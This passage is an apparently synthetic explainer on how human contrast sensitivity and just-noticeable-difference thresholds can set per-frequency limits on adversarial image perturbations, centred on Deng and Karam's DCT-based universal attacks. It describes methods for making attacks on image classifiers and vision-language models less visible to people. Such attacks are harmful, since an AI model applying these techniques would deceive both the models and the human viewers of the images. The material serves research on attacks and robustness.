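# Just-noticeable-difference thresholds as limits on adversarial image perturbations

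## Adversarial perturbations, visibility thresholds and spatial frequency

An adversarial perturbation is a change added to an image so that a model misclassifies it. The model is usually an image classifier, which takes an image's pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". The attacker normally intends the change to go unnoticed, so that a person still sees an ordinary photograph of a cat while the classifier returns "truck". Szegedy and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. Later attacks of this kind have also kept the change small, a rule that *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes as an upper bound, ε, on the size of the change.

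Most perturbations are made for one image, but a universal perturbation is a single change that works on many. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, computed universal perturbations from 10,000 photographs, added them to 50,000 others, and measured the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changed. Universal perturbations are hard to hide because the same pattern falls on smooth sky in one picture and on gravel in another.

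Researchers usually try to keep adversarial perturbations from being noticed by setting one limit on how much any pixel can change. Deng and Karam instead took their limits from the just-noticeable difference (JND), a measure from psychophysics of the smallest change people can notice. This gave them a separate limit for each of 64 patterns, from coarse to fine.

### The pixel limit

Write $x$ for the image, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $f$ for the classifier. In the formal definition that *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) gives for images, a perturbation succeeds when $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$ while $\|\delta\|_p < \epsilon$. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ is a rule that reduces the whole perturbation to one size. With $p=2$ it is the ordinary Euclidean length. With $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel, and this version (with equality allowed) gives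 the pixel limit:

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \leq \epsilon$$

An 8-bit image stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often let a perturbation change each value by at most ε = 8, which they also write as 8/255, or about 0.031 of the full range. A pixel with the value 120 may then end up anywhere from 112 to 128, wherever it lies in the picture. In a colour image, the limit applies to each of the three colour values.

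Limiting each pixel's change to at most ε is convenient for mathematical reasons that don't depend on human vision. A program can enforce the limit by clipping each change to the range from −ε to ε, regardless of the image's content. The most damaging perturbation is also easy to find for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, because every pixel changes by the full ε in whichever direction its weight makes harmful.

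It is harder to establish whether researchers chose the limit for convenience, since few gave a reason. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured their attacks with pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because earlier papers had, and the rest offered no justification. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) likewise describes the norm as a proxy for human perception that rests on an assumption most work leaves implicit.

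Pixel norms do not reliably measure how visible a change is. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) observed that changing only the top-left pixel by ε gives the same maximum change as changing the entire image by ε, though it treated this as a technicality of little practical importance. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives the example of shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, which hardly anyone will notice but which, for most images, is a large change in any pixel norm.

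Some recent work no longer equates a small ε with invisibility. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses ε = 8/255 as its main setting but does not claim that the change is invisible, because close inspection reveals it in a minority of images. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, does not call its perturbations at ε = 8, 16 and 32 "imperceptible". In a user study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants who knew to look for changes flagged 27.4% of the images altered at ε = 8, though some of those answers must have been guesses.

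### What "just noticeable" means

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that an observer detects at a stated rate under stated viewing conditions.

*Contrast sensitivity and subjective visual disturbances across the psychosis continuum* describes a typical contrast-detection task. On each trial, the participant sees two patches of visual noise for 750 milliseconds each, with a one-second gap between them. One patch also contains a faint grating of vertical stripes, and the participant presses 1 or 2 to indicate which. The strength of the stripes varies at random among six levels, and 80 trials take about five minutes. Psychologists call this design two-interval forced choice, a kind of two-alternative forced choice. Participants must choose even when they see no stripes, so someone who never sees them will still be right about half the time.

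Plot the share of correct answers against the strength of the stimulus and the result is a psychometric curve, an S-shaped rise from 50% towards 100%. *Bayesian Inference of Two-Dimensional Contrast Sensitivity Function* uses a logistic form of it, which can be rewritten as

$$P(c) = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma-\ell}{1+(\alpha/c)^{\beta}}$$

$c$ is the strength of the stimulus, and $\gamma$ is the guess rate, which is 1/2 with two choices. The lapse rate $\ell$ accounts for slips such as pressing the wrong key, $\beta$ sets the steepness of the curve, and $\alpha$ is its midpoint. With two choices and no lapses, $P(\alpha)$ is 75%. Experimenters commonly report this midpoint as the JND. *Perception during double-step saccades*, a study of vision around eye movements, does so with a slightly different curve.

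Accuracy changes smoothly around the 75% point that defines the JND. With $\beta = 3$, for example, the observer is right 94% of the time at twice the JND and 56% of the time at half the JND, which is still better than guessing. If the observer guesses whenever they don't see the stimulus, 75% correct means seeing it on half the trials, and 56% correct means seeing it on one trial in nine. On these assumptions, a person who inspects ten pictures, each altered at half the JND, would spot at least one alteration with probability $1-(8/9)^{10}$, or about 69%, if the ten looks are independent. A perturbation below the JND is therefore seldom seen, but how seldom depends on how far below the JND it is and on the number of looks.

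The criterion also varies between laboratories. According to *A review of human sensory dynamics*, common procedures yield values that correspond to detection probabilities of roughly 65 to 80%, so two published JNDs for the same stimulus can differ simply because they were measured with different methods. The threshold used to limit perturbations is the size of change that a model of vision predicts to be just noticeable, and it depends on the criterion used in the experiments that supplied the model's constants.

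The oldest regularity about JNDs is Weber's law, after the nineteenth-century physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber, who studied lifted weights:

$$\text{JND} = k \cdot I$$

Weber's law states that the just-noticeable difference is $\Delta I = kI$, where $I$ is the intensity of the original stimulus and $k$ is a constant called the Weber fraction. If $k = 0.05$, a 100-gram weight must gain 5 grams before people notice, and a 200-gram weight must gain 10. The fraction also depends on how reliably people must detect the difference, and *Weber’s Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* defines it for a stated probability of choosing correctly. For brightness, the law works well in daylight but breaks down in dim light.

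### The JND of a person and the JND of a model

Some papers on machine vision use "JND" for a quantity that involves no human observer. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images*, Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural (2021) start from an image that the model labels correctly and distort it in small steps until the label becomes wrong. They call the difference between the original and the first mislabelled image the model's JND. Their procedure penalises large changes and abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels to keep the image looking natural, but the definition does not depend on whether a person can see the change.

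Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, applied the term to systems that answer questions about pictures in text. They defined it as the smallest change in a stimulus at which such a system detects a difference between two inputs. They assembled about 489,000 stimuli and found that the systems they tested, including GPT-4o, often missed differences that people see easily. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, applied the idea to a network's features, the intermediate numbers it computes from an image. They looked for the largest distortion of these features that keeps performance on a task within a set tolerance. One use is to store the features with less precision.

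A model's JND is different from a person's, and a small value of one does not imply a small value of the other. Akan and colleagues follow the model's own gradient, the direction in which its error grows fastest, and a tiny change in that direction can alter its answer. Chen and colleagues apply ordinary distortions such as a loss of contrast, and a large change may have no effect on the answer. The two studies use different models and tasks, so their numbers cannot be compared directly, but they show that a model's JND depends on the kind of change. A successful adversarial perturbation is large enough to change the model's label but below the JND of the people who will look at the picture, so its upper limit must come from a human JND.

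### Contrast, visual angle and cycles per degree

Vision scientists measure human JNDs for patterns using gratings, which are regular stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave. The two main properties of a grating are how much its stripes differ in brightness and how closely they are spaced.

The strength is the contrast. For a grating the usual measure is Michelson contrast,

$$C = \frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}+L_{\min}}$$

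The brightest parts of the grating have the luminance $L_{\max}$ and the darkest parts have $L_{\min}$, both in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Stripes that alternate between 102 and 98 cd/m² have a contrast of 0.02. The six levels in the forced-choice experiment above ran from 0.005 to 0.029, which on a background of 100 cd/m² means departures of between half a unit and about three units. Contrast describes the light that leaves the screen, while ε describes numbers in a file, so the same perturbation can have different contrasts on two displays.

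The closeness of the stripes is the spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance. Coarse patterns have low frequencies and fine patterns high ones. An image file fixes this number in cycles per pixel, but the eye receives something else, since a pattern looks finer from across the room than from arm's length. Vision scientists therefore measure size as visual angle, the angle that an object takes up at the eye. An object of width $s$ at distance $d$ covers

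$$\theta = 2\arctan\frac{s}{2d}$$

and spatial frequency as the eye receives it comes in cycles per degree of this angle.

Converting pixels into degrees requires the viewing distance and the pixel density of the screen. Deng and Karam assume 60 cm and 31.5 pixels per cm (80 pixels per inch). At that distance, one degree covers 1.047 cm of screen, or about 33 pixels. A pattern that repeats every 16 pixels therefore has about 2 cycles per degree. The finest pattern that a row of pixels can carry, with light and dark pixels alternating, repeats every 2 pixels and has about 16.5 cycles per degree.

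If the viewer moves back to 120 cm, each degree covers 66 pixels, and the 16-pixel pattern has about 4 cycles per degree. If the viewer instead stays at 60 cm and enlarges the picture four times, the pattern repeats every 64 screen pixels and drops to about 0.5 cycles per degree, even though the file is the same. Because people's sensitivity depends on cycles per degree, a claim that a perturbation is below the JND is incomplete without the viewing distance, pixel density and magnification.

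### The 8 by 8 discrete cosine transform

A real perturbation is a jumble of coarse and fine patterns. To limit each by its own threshold, one first has to separate them, and Deng and Karam do so with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a standard tool of image compression. They cut the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so that a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 784 blocks. The transform then rewrites the 64 pixel values of each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns. Each weight is a DCT coefficient:

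$$X(k_1,k_2)=\sum_{n_1=0}^{7}\sum_{n_2=0}^{7} x(n_1,n_2)\,a(k_1)\,a(k_2)\cos\frac{\pi(2n_1+1)k_1}{16}\cos\frac{\pi(2n_2+1)k_2}{16}$$

with $a(0)=\sqrt{1/8}$ and $a(k)=1/2$ for every other $k$. The pair $(n_1,n_2)$ gives a pixel's place in the block. The pair $(k_1,k_2)$ gives the pattern: $k_1$ counts the half-cycles that fit into the block in one direction and $k_2$ those in the other.

When both indices are 0, the cosines equal 1 and the pattern is flat. Its coefficient is the sum of the 64 pixel values divided by 8, which is 8 times the block's mean. A uniform block with the value 100 has a first coefficient of 800, and its other coefficients are all 0. The pattern (0, 1) goes from light to dark once across the block, which is half a cycle in 8 pixels, or one cycle in 16. Under Deng and Karam's viewing conditions, this is the 2 cycles per degree worked out above. The pattern (0, 7) has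 about 14 cycles per degree, and (7, 7), which varies in both directions, has about 20.

The transform loses no information, because multiplying each pattern by its coefficient and adding the 64 results gives back the original block. It also preserves the sum of the squared values, so the squared coefficients show how a perturbation is divided among the patterns. For example, one perturbation might add 8 to every pixel of a block, while another adds and subtracts 8 in a checkerboard. Both reach the pixel limit ε = 8 exactly, and both have a sum of squares of 4,096. In the DCT, the flat shift changes only the first coefficient, by 64. The checkerboard does not change the first coefficient and puts about two thirds of its sum of squares into the finest pattern, (7, 7), whose coefficient changes by about 53. People are much less sensitive to patterns that fine than to patterns of a few cycles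 per degree, so setting a separate limit for each coefficient can allow larger changes to the finest patterns.

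## Why people notice coarse changes more readily than fine ones

Human vision is more sensitive to some spatial frequencies than to others, so people can see one change and miss another of the same amplitude. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) describes these differences by plotting sensitivity, defined as 1 divided by threshold contrast, against spatial frequency. Someone who needs a contrast of 0.005 to detect a grating has a sensitivity of 200 at that grating's frequency, and someone who needs 0.05 has a sensitivity of 20.

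### Measuring the curve with gratings

Schade published the first human contrast sensitivity function (CSF) in 1956. Campbell and Robson based their apparatus on his for *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings* (1968). They displayed gratings on a cathode-ray tube with a mean luminance of 500 cd/m² and kept that mean constant at every contrast, so that observers could not detect a grating from a change in overall brightness. The stripes appeared and vanished once every two seconds. The observer looked with one eye through an artificial pupil 2.5 mm wide and adjusted the contrast until the stripes were barely detectable. Each threshold is based on five or ten such settings, and Campbell and Robson were the only observers.

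The experiment used two viewing distances, 57 and 285 cm, because the tube could not display very fine stripes at full contrast. The same stripes have five times as many cycles per degree at the longer distance. At 285 cm, with a grating that filled a square 2 degrees wide, Campbell was most sensitive at 4 cycles per degree and less sensitive to both coarser and finer stripes.

Newer experiments often use Gabor patterns, which are gratings that fade out towards their edges. In *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss in OPA1-Related Autosomal Dominant Optic Atrophy*, Majander, João and colleagues (2017) showed patients and healthy volunteers Gabor patterns of 0.25 to 16 cycles per degree for half a second each, and participants pressed one of two buttons to report whether they had seen anything. A staircase procedure lowered the contrast after each "yes" and raised it after each "no", so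 it settled around the threshold. Measuring the whole curve took about 20 minutes per person. Unlike forced choice, both this method and Campbell and Robson's depend on how readily a person reports a faint pattern.

Many textbooks illustrate the CSF with the Campbell-Robson chart, a grating that becomes finer from left to right while its contrast changes from bottom to top. The border between visible stripes and apparently plain grey is not a reliable measure of the viewer's own CSF, although it looks like one. In *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity Function*, Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021) had 170 adults and children fit a curve to that border, then measured their CSFs and found that the two did not agree.

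### A threshold for each frequency

A CSF describes sine-wave gratings, and a perturbation is not a sine wave. Campbell and Robson's main question was whether thresholds for sine waves could predict the visibility of other patterns. They used square-wave gratings, whose stripes have sharp edges. Fourier's theorem states that a square wave of contrast $m$ is a sum of sine waves:

$$\frac{4m}{\pi}\left(\sin 2\pi f x+\tfrac{1}{3}\sin 2\pi(3f)x+\tfrac{1}{5}\sin 2\pi(5f)x+\dots\right)$$

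The first component of a square wave with contrast $m$ has the frequency $f$ of the stripes and a contrast of $4m/\pi$, or $1.273m$. The next has three times the frequency and a third of the contrast. If people detect the square wave by its first component alone, they should be 1.273 times as sensitive to the square wave as to a sine wave of the same frequency. The measured ratio for Campbell was 1.280, with a standard error of 0.025. The ratio held for frequencies as low as about 0.8 cycles per degree. Below that, the square wave was easier to see than its first component could explain, because the finer components fell closer to the peak of the sensitivity curve.

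Campbell and Robson raised the contrast of a sine-wave grating and a matching square-wave grating together until the observer could tell them apart. This happened when the square wave's component at three times the grating's frequency reached its own threshold. For gratings of 8 cycles per degree, telling them apart took about 40 times the contrast needed to see the stripes at all. Below that contrast, the square wave's sharp edges made no visible difference.

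These results support giving each DCT coefficient its own limit, since each component near threshold behaved much as if it were alone. They provide less assurance that a perturbation with many components, all slightly below their thresholds, will be invisible. Predicting the visibility of such a mixture requires pooling the components' effects.

### A peak between two unequal slopes

Contrast sensitivity in daylight usually peaks at 3 to 5 cycles per degree, according to Casile, Victor and Rucci's *Contrast sensitivity reveals an oculomotor strategy for temporally encoding space* (2019). *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (2025) puts the peak at 2 to 4, and *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) puts it at 4 to 6. Individual peaks range from 2 to 6 according to *Beauty and the beholder*, which also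 describes sensitivity dropping sharply above the peak and more gently below it.

The square-wave experiment gives a rough idea of how unequal the slopes are. At 8 cycles per degree, Campbell could tell the gratings apart at 40 times the threshold contrast. The square wave's component at 24 cycles per degree then had a third of that contrast, so its threshold was about 13 times the threshold at 8. At 1.4 cycles per degree, he could tell the gratings apart almost as soon as he could see them, so his threshold at 4.2 was about a third of his threshold at 1.4. Tripling the frequency on the upper slope thus raised his threshold by a factor of about 13, while dividing it by three on the lower slope raised his threshold by a factor of about 3.

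People are therefore most sensitive to low-to-middle frequencies, not the lowest. The common statement that people are "more sensitive to low frequencies" is true in comparison with fine detail, but not for luminance that changes very slowly across a picture. Suppose a perturbation gradually brightens a 224-pixel-wide image from left to right. On Deng and Karam's screen, viewed from 60 cm, the image is about 6.8 degrees wide and contains half a cycle of this change, or 0.07 cycles per degree. Smooth gradients like this lie below the peak of the sensitivity curve, as *Edges and gradients in lightness illusions* points out, and people easily miss them.

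At 32 pixels per degree of visual angle, the coarsest striped pattern within a block of the 8 by 8 transform has 2 cycles per degree. The transform has no separate coefficient for a slower gradient, which appears mainly in the blocks' first coefficients, as small differences in mean brightness from one block to the next. If the first coefficients instead rise and fall in alternate blocks along a row, the pattern repeats every 16 pixels, which is again 2 cycles per degree, and it has sharp edges. The same change to a first coefficient can therefore be hard or easy to see, depending on how the neighbouring blocks change.

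### Why sensitivity falls at high frequencies

The first cause is blur. Light scatters inside the eye, the eye focuses it imperfectly, and diffraction at the pupil sets a maximum spatial frequency that can reach the retina. Blur spreads light from each bright stripe onto the dark stripes beside it, which reduces contrast only near the edges of wide stripes but throughout narrow ones. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) built *castleCSF*, a model of the contrast sensitivity function (CSF), from many earlier measurements. They conclude from previous work that the eye's optics can explain the whole fall in sensitivity at high frequencies in one standard case, when a grating with a fixed number of cycles falls on the fovea, the small central part of the retina that people use to inspect things.

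The spacing of the cones, the receptors used in daylight, also limits how much fine detail people can see. Cones sample the blurred image at separate points, and a regular row of samples can represent a grating only if at least two samples fall within each cycle. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025) associates the fall in sensitivity at high frequencies with the eye's optics for luminance patterns and with cone density for colour patterns.

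Retinal ganglion cells carry signals from the eye to the brain. Each cell responds to light on one patch of the retina, called its receptive field. The centre of this field averages the signals from the cones inside it, so stripes narrower than the centre largely cancel out. In *An image-computable spatio-chromatic receptive field model of the midget retinal ganglion cell*, Cottaris, Wandell and Brainard (2026) modelled the most numerous type of ganglion cell from anatomical and physiological data. In their model, a centre draws on one cone in the fovea, two or three cones at 6 degrees from it, and six to nine at 20 degrees. Averaging over cones therefore removes detail from peripheral vision but hardly any from the spot a person is looking at.

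Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, measured how fine a pattern can get before people stop seeing it. They slid a display on rails towards or away from 18 observers, which let them vary the fineness of a high-contrast pattern without resampling the image. The mean limit for black-and-white patterns was 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree, since a cycle needs two pixels. Some individuals reached 120 pixels per degree. The usual figure of 60 pixels per degree, which comes from the 20/20 line of the eye chart, is well below both.

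Deng and Karam's screen has about 33 pixels per degree at 60 cm, so even its finest pattern is coarse enough for people to resolve. A high-contrast version of that pattern would reach the average limit of human resolution at about 170 cm, while a faint version disappears at a much shorter distance. Fine perturbations are hard to see at an ordinary distance because they have low contrast at a spatial frequency where sensitivity is poor, but they become visible with enough contrast.

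### Why sensitivity falls at low frequencies

Researchers agree less about why sensitivity also falls for very wide stripes. The traditional explanation is surround inhibition, also known as lateral inhibition. A typical ganglion cell responds to light in its centre, and light in the surrounding ring reduces that response. A stripe as wide as the centre excites the cell with little inhibition. A much wider stripe covers both the centre and the ring, so the two effects partly cancel. Ashraf and colleagues adopt this explanation in *castleCSF* and link the inhibition to the eye's ability to cope with scenes that span a huge range of luminance.

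A second account, the theory of efficient coding, suggests why the retina might work this way. The amplitude of natural images falls roughly as 1 divided by frequency, a regularity that *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) uses to weight its comparison of filters with the human CSF. Power is the square of amplitude, so it roughly quadruples each time the frequency halves. Most of this power arises because neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, so a retina that transmitted it in full would send much the same information many times. According to the theory, ganglion cells respond weakly to low frequencies to avoid this repetition. In 1992, Atick and Redlich calculated which filter would best remove the redundancy from natural images, and it closely resembled the CSF.

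Efficient coding and surround inhibition are compatible explanations, because efficient coding is a purpose and surround inhibition is a mechanism that could serve it. Casile and colleagues describe a problem for both. Macaques have nearly the same CSF as people, but their ganglion cells respond far more strongly to coarse gratings than the CSF would suggest. For the cells alone to produce the CSF, their surrounds would have to be more than twice as strong as recordings show.

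Casile and colleagues propose that eye movements explain the difference. Physiologists usually record from ganglion cells while the eye is immobile, but a person's eyes drift constantly, even during a steady gaze. This drift makes a still pattern flicker on the retina, and fine patterns flicker much more than coarse ones. If the eye drifts by 0.05 degrees, a grating of 1 cycle per degree moves by a twentieth of a cycle, and the light at any one cone hardly changes. A grating of 8 cycles per degree moves by two fifths of a cycle, which can replace most of a bright stripe with a dark one. If the visual system responds mainly to change, it will respond weakly to coarse patterns.

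To test the idea, researchers recorded the eye movements of five women aged 21 to 31 who were trying to detect a faint grating of 10 cycles per degree. A bite bar kept each woman's head still, and the tracker took 1,000 readings a second. The researchers kept only the periods of slow drift, without blinks or sudden jumps. They then moved simulated gratings of 0.1 to 60 cycles per degree along the recorded paths and calculated the responses of two types of ganglion cell, using properties taken from recordings in macaques. They excluded responses slower than about 0.6 Hz.

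With drift, a fixed weighted sum of the two cell types closely followed the human CSF. Without it, the predicted sensitivity stayed high at low spatial frequencies. The same sum also reproduced how the fall in sensitivity at low spatial frequencies fades as gratings flicker faster, with the change occurring at around 3 Hz. Casile and colleagues then simulated earlier experiments in which equipment cancelled most of the image's motion on the retina. Reducing the drift constant from 250 to 2, which shrinks the movements about elevenfold, lowered overall sensitivity and moved the peak from 4 to 5.5 cycles per degree, as in the real experiments.

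One set of assumptions fits three kinds of measurement, which is good evidence for the account. But the evidence comes from a simulation, and the researchers did not alter anyone's eye movements to see whether sensitivity changed. The eye drift data came from five people looking at gratings of one frequency. The account also depends on ganglion cells being almost insensitive to changes slower than about 0.3 Hz, where measurement is difficult. Casile and colleagues do not rule out other contributions to the curve, and their simulated cells also have inhibitory surrounds.

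Someone setting limits for still pictures can use the measured curve whichever account is right, unless the viewer flips quickly back and forth between the original and the altered image. Flipping makes the perturbation flicker, and its coarse components become easier to see because sensitivity no longer falls at low spatial frequencies.

### How luminance, area and eccentricity change the curve

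There is no single human CSF, because the curve depends on the conditions of viewing. Most experiments vary only two or three conditions, so Ashraf and colleagues combined 18 datasets for castleCSF. The model predicts sensitivity from spatial frequency, flicker rate, luminance, pattern area, distance from the centre of gaze, and colour. Near its peak, the curve for still luminance patterns has the form

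$$S(\rho)\propto 10^{-(\log_{10}\rho-\log_{10}\rho_m)^2/w}$$

where $\rho$ is the spatial frequency, $\rho_m$ sets the position of the peak and $w$ the width of the curve. On logarithmic axes this is a parabola. The model cuts off its low-frequency side at a plateau, so that sensitivity falls only so far.

When Campbell and Robson lowered a screen's luminance from 500 to 0.05 cd/m², sensitivity fell and the contrast sensitivity curve moved towards lower frequencies. In dim light, sensitivity grows with the square root of luminance (the DeVries-Rose law), so a screen four times as bright makes the eye twice as sensitive. In brighter light, sensitivity stays about constant (Weber's law). Coarse patterns reach this constant range at a lower luminance than fine ones, so turning up a dim screen may reveal fine changes after coarse ones have stopped becoming easier to see. Above roughly 1,000 to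 2,000 cd/m², sensitivity to luminance patterns declines, mostly at low frequencies.

Larger patterns are easier to detect, up to a limit. In castleCSF, the effect of area $a$ at a given frequency is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+a_x/a}}, \qquad a_x=\frac{a_0}{1+(\rho/\rho_0)^2}$$

where $a_x$ is the critical area and $a_0$ and $\rho_0$ are constants fitted to the data. A pattern as large as the critical area gives 71% of the greatest possible sensitivity, and one a tenth as large gives 30%. The critical area shrinks as frequency rises, so coarse patterns gain more from spreading out.

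Campbell and Robson found that coarse stripes are easier to see when more of them are visible. When they enlarged the grating from 2 to 10 degrees across, sensitivity below 3 cycles per degree rose substantially. They also noted that thresholds rise when fewer than four cycles are visible. An 8 by 8 pixel block on Deng and Karam's screen is about 0.24 degrees wide and contains only half a cycle of its coarsest stripes, so a change confined to that block is harder to see than the same stripes continued across the picture. This matters for universal perturbations, whose patterns often extend over the entire image.

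Sensitivity also falls with eccentricity, the angle between a pattern and the point where a person is looking, and it falls faster for fine patterns than for coarse ones. In the sliding-display study, Ashraf and colleagues found that the resolution limit for black-and-white patterns was about 20 cycles per degree at 10 degrees, 2.3 times lower than in the fovea. For the two kinds of colour pattern they tested, it was nearly five times lower. Mullen and Kingdom (2002) also describe very steep declines in red-green sensitivity away from the fovea. However, a person inspecting an image can look directly at any part of it, so limits meant to hold under inspection need to use foveal sensitivity across the whole image.

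### Colour patterns

Researchers study colour alone by using gratings whose stripes differ in colour but have equal luminance. Mullen (1985) made such gratings for *The contrast sensitivity of human colour vision to red-green and blue-yellow chromatic gratings* by combining two single-coloured gratings so that the bright stripes of one fell on the dark stripes of the other. She corrected for how the eye focuses different colours differently and adjusted the balance between the two colours at each frequency.

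Sensitivity to the colour gratings did not fall at low frequencies, even below 0.1 cycles per degree. People could no longer detect them beyond 11 or 12 cycles per degree. Mullen also compared the colour gratings with single-coloured ones of the same mean luminance. People were more sensitive to the colour gratings below 0.5 cycles per degree and more sensitive to luminance above it.

Gradual colour shifts across a picture are easier to notice than gradual changes in brightness. Suppose a perturbation slowly raises the red values and lowers the green ones towards one side of the picture, each by no more than 8. This perturbation and a gradual brightening by 8 both satisfy the pixel limit ε = 8, but the change in tint remains visible, while the eye's weak response to gradual luminance changes helps to hide the brightening.

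The usual explanation is that the colour pathways have little or no surround inhibition. But drift moves colour gratings across the retina too, which raises a question for the eye-movement account. One possible answer is that the colour pathways respond well to unchanging patterns. castleCSF models them this way, although it includes a similar channel for luminance.

The evidence is less consistent at high frequencies. The 2025 resolution study found a limit for red-green patterns of 89 pixels per degree, or about 44 cycles per degree, almost four times Mullen's figure. The yellow-violet limit was 53 pixels per degree, or about 26 cycles per degree. The results probably differ because Mullen matched the luminance of the colours for each observer, whereas Ashraf and colleagues deliberately used the same patterns for everyone. Two colours that are equally bright to an average observer differ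 slightly in brightness to most people, who can use that difference to detect fine stripes.

Some image-comparison methods nevertheless discount fine colour detail. *JLD* (2026) proposes a perceptual distance measure that blurs the images' colour components before comparing them but leaves luminance unchanged. This fits how colour vision behaves in isolation. For a perturbation on an ordinary display, the 2025 results are safer to rely on, because the colours will not have been matched to each viewer.

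A real perturbation usually changes luminance and colour together. castleCSF treats them as three mechanisms (light-dark, red-green and yellow-violet) and predicts that a pattern is just detectable when

$$(S_{A}C_{A})^2+(S_{RG}C_{RG})^2+(S_{YV}C_{YV})^2=1$$

Each $C$ is the contrast in one mechanism, and each $S$ is the sensitivity to that contrast. A contrast at three quarters of its threshold contributes 0.5625, which is below the limit of 1. Two such contrasts together contribute 1.125, which the model predicts people will detect. A perturbation can therefore pass separate checks on luminance and colour and still be visible.

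### How accurate the predictions are

castleCSF fits its 18 datasets with an error of 3.59 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 1.5 in sensitivity. Ashraf and colleagues note that observers differ from one another by about as much. They also trained a neural network on the same data, and it did worse, with an error of 5.8 decibels, or nearly a factor of 2, and implausible predictions between the measured points.

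Because laboratories use different methods, Ashraf and colleagues shifted each dataset up or down as a whole to fit the model before calculating the quoted accuracy. The model is therefore better at predicting how sensitivity changes between conditions than at predicting the exact threshold in a new experiment. It also describes an average observer, and about half of all viewers will be more sensitive, so a limit meant to hold for most people must be below the predicted threshold.

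castleCSF does not take account of a grating's orientation, and it covers only simple patterns on plain backgrounds. Texture in a photograph can raise thresholds well above its predictions through masking.

*elaTCSF* (2025) uses castleCSF's luminance equation to model flicker, which matters for displays with a variable refresh rate but not for still images. For still patterns, *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* and *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* both used castleCSF in 2025 as their standard for human vision.

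### Equal amplitude, unequal visibility

Two striped perturbations that both change pixel values by up to 8 can differ in visibility if one repeats every 8 pixels and the other every 2. Viewed from 60 cm on Deng and Karam's screen, they have about 4 and 16.5 cycles per degree. The first is at the peak of the contrast sensitivity curve and the second is far down the steep slope, so an ε low enough to hide the first is much lower than the ε needed to hide the second.

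Replacing the pixel limit with a standard image-quality measure may not solve the problem. *Evaluating quality metrics* found that few of the measures it tested match human sensitivity across frequencies. Some respond too strongly to coarse distortions. SSIM, a widely used index of structural similarity, responds most strongly to fine ones, so a perturbation with a good SSIM score may still have its energy at the frequencies people see best.

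Models also have their own sensitivity curves. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested how well systems that take both images and text could detect patterns of different frequencies. Most were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones. The test measured whether the systems could report a pattern, not how easily a perturbation misleads them, but it shows that a model may readily detect a change that people barely notice.

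The frequency that counts is the one at the eye, so distance and enlargement move both striped patterns along the curve:

| Viewing condition | Stripes repeating every 8 pixels | Stripes repeating every 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm, normal size | 4 cycles per degree | 16.5 cycles per degree |
| 240 cm, normal size | 16.5 cycles per degree | 66 cycles per degree |
| 60 cm, enlarged four times | 1 cycle per degree | 4 cycles per degree |

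At 240 cm, the finer stripes are too fine for even the sharpest-eyed observers in the 2025 study to resolve. At 60 cm with fourfold enlargement, they fall where contrast sensitivity peaks. Limits calculated for 60 cm and normal size allow the largest changes in fine patterns, which a viewer who enlarges the picture will see best.

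## Calculating a visibility threshold for each frequency

Deng and Karam set a limit for each of the 64 DCT patterns by calculating how far its coefficient can change before people notice. They use a model that Ahumada and Peterson published in 1992 for image compression. JPEG compression divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, so a coefficient in the decompressed image can be wrong by up to half a step. Ahumada and Peterson wanted step sizes that would keep these errors invisible. An adversarial perturbation also changes DCT coefficients, so the same thresholds can limit it.

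The calculation starts from the viewing conditions and finds each pattern's frequency and orientation. It then predicts the smallest visible change in luminance and converts that change into a limit on that pattern's coefficient.

### Viewing conditions

At Deng and Karam's viewing distance of 60 cm, each pixel is about 0.0303 degrees wide. Their display's luminance ranges from $L_{\min}=0$ to $L_{\max}=175$ cd/m². They calculate thresholds for a mid-grey background with the pixel value 128, and take its luminance to be

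$$L=L_{\min}+128\,\frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{255}=87.8\ \text{cd/m}^2$$

This is a single background for every image. A dark or bright block needs different thresholds.

### Frequency and orientation

For pixels of width $w$ degrees, the pattern $(k_1,k_2)$ has the spatial frequency

$$f(k_1,k_2)=\frac{1}{16w}\sqrt{k_1^2+k_2^2}$$

The 16 is twice the block's width in pixels, because each index counts half-cycles across the block. Under Deng and Karam's conditions, $1/(16w)$ is 2.06 cycles per degree, so pattern (0, 3) has 6.2 cycles per degree and (7, 7) has 20.4.

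For square pixels, the orientation term is

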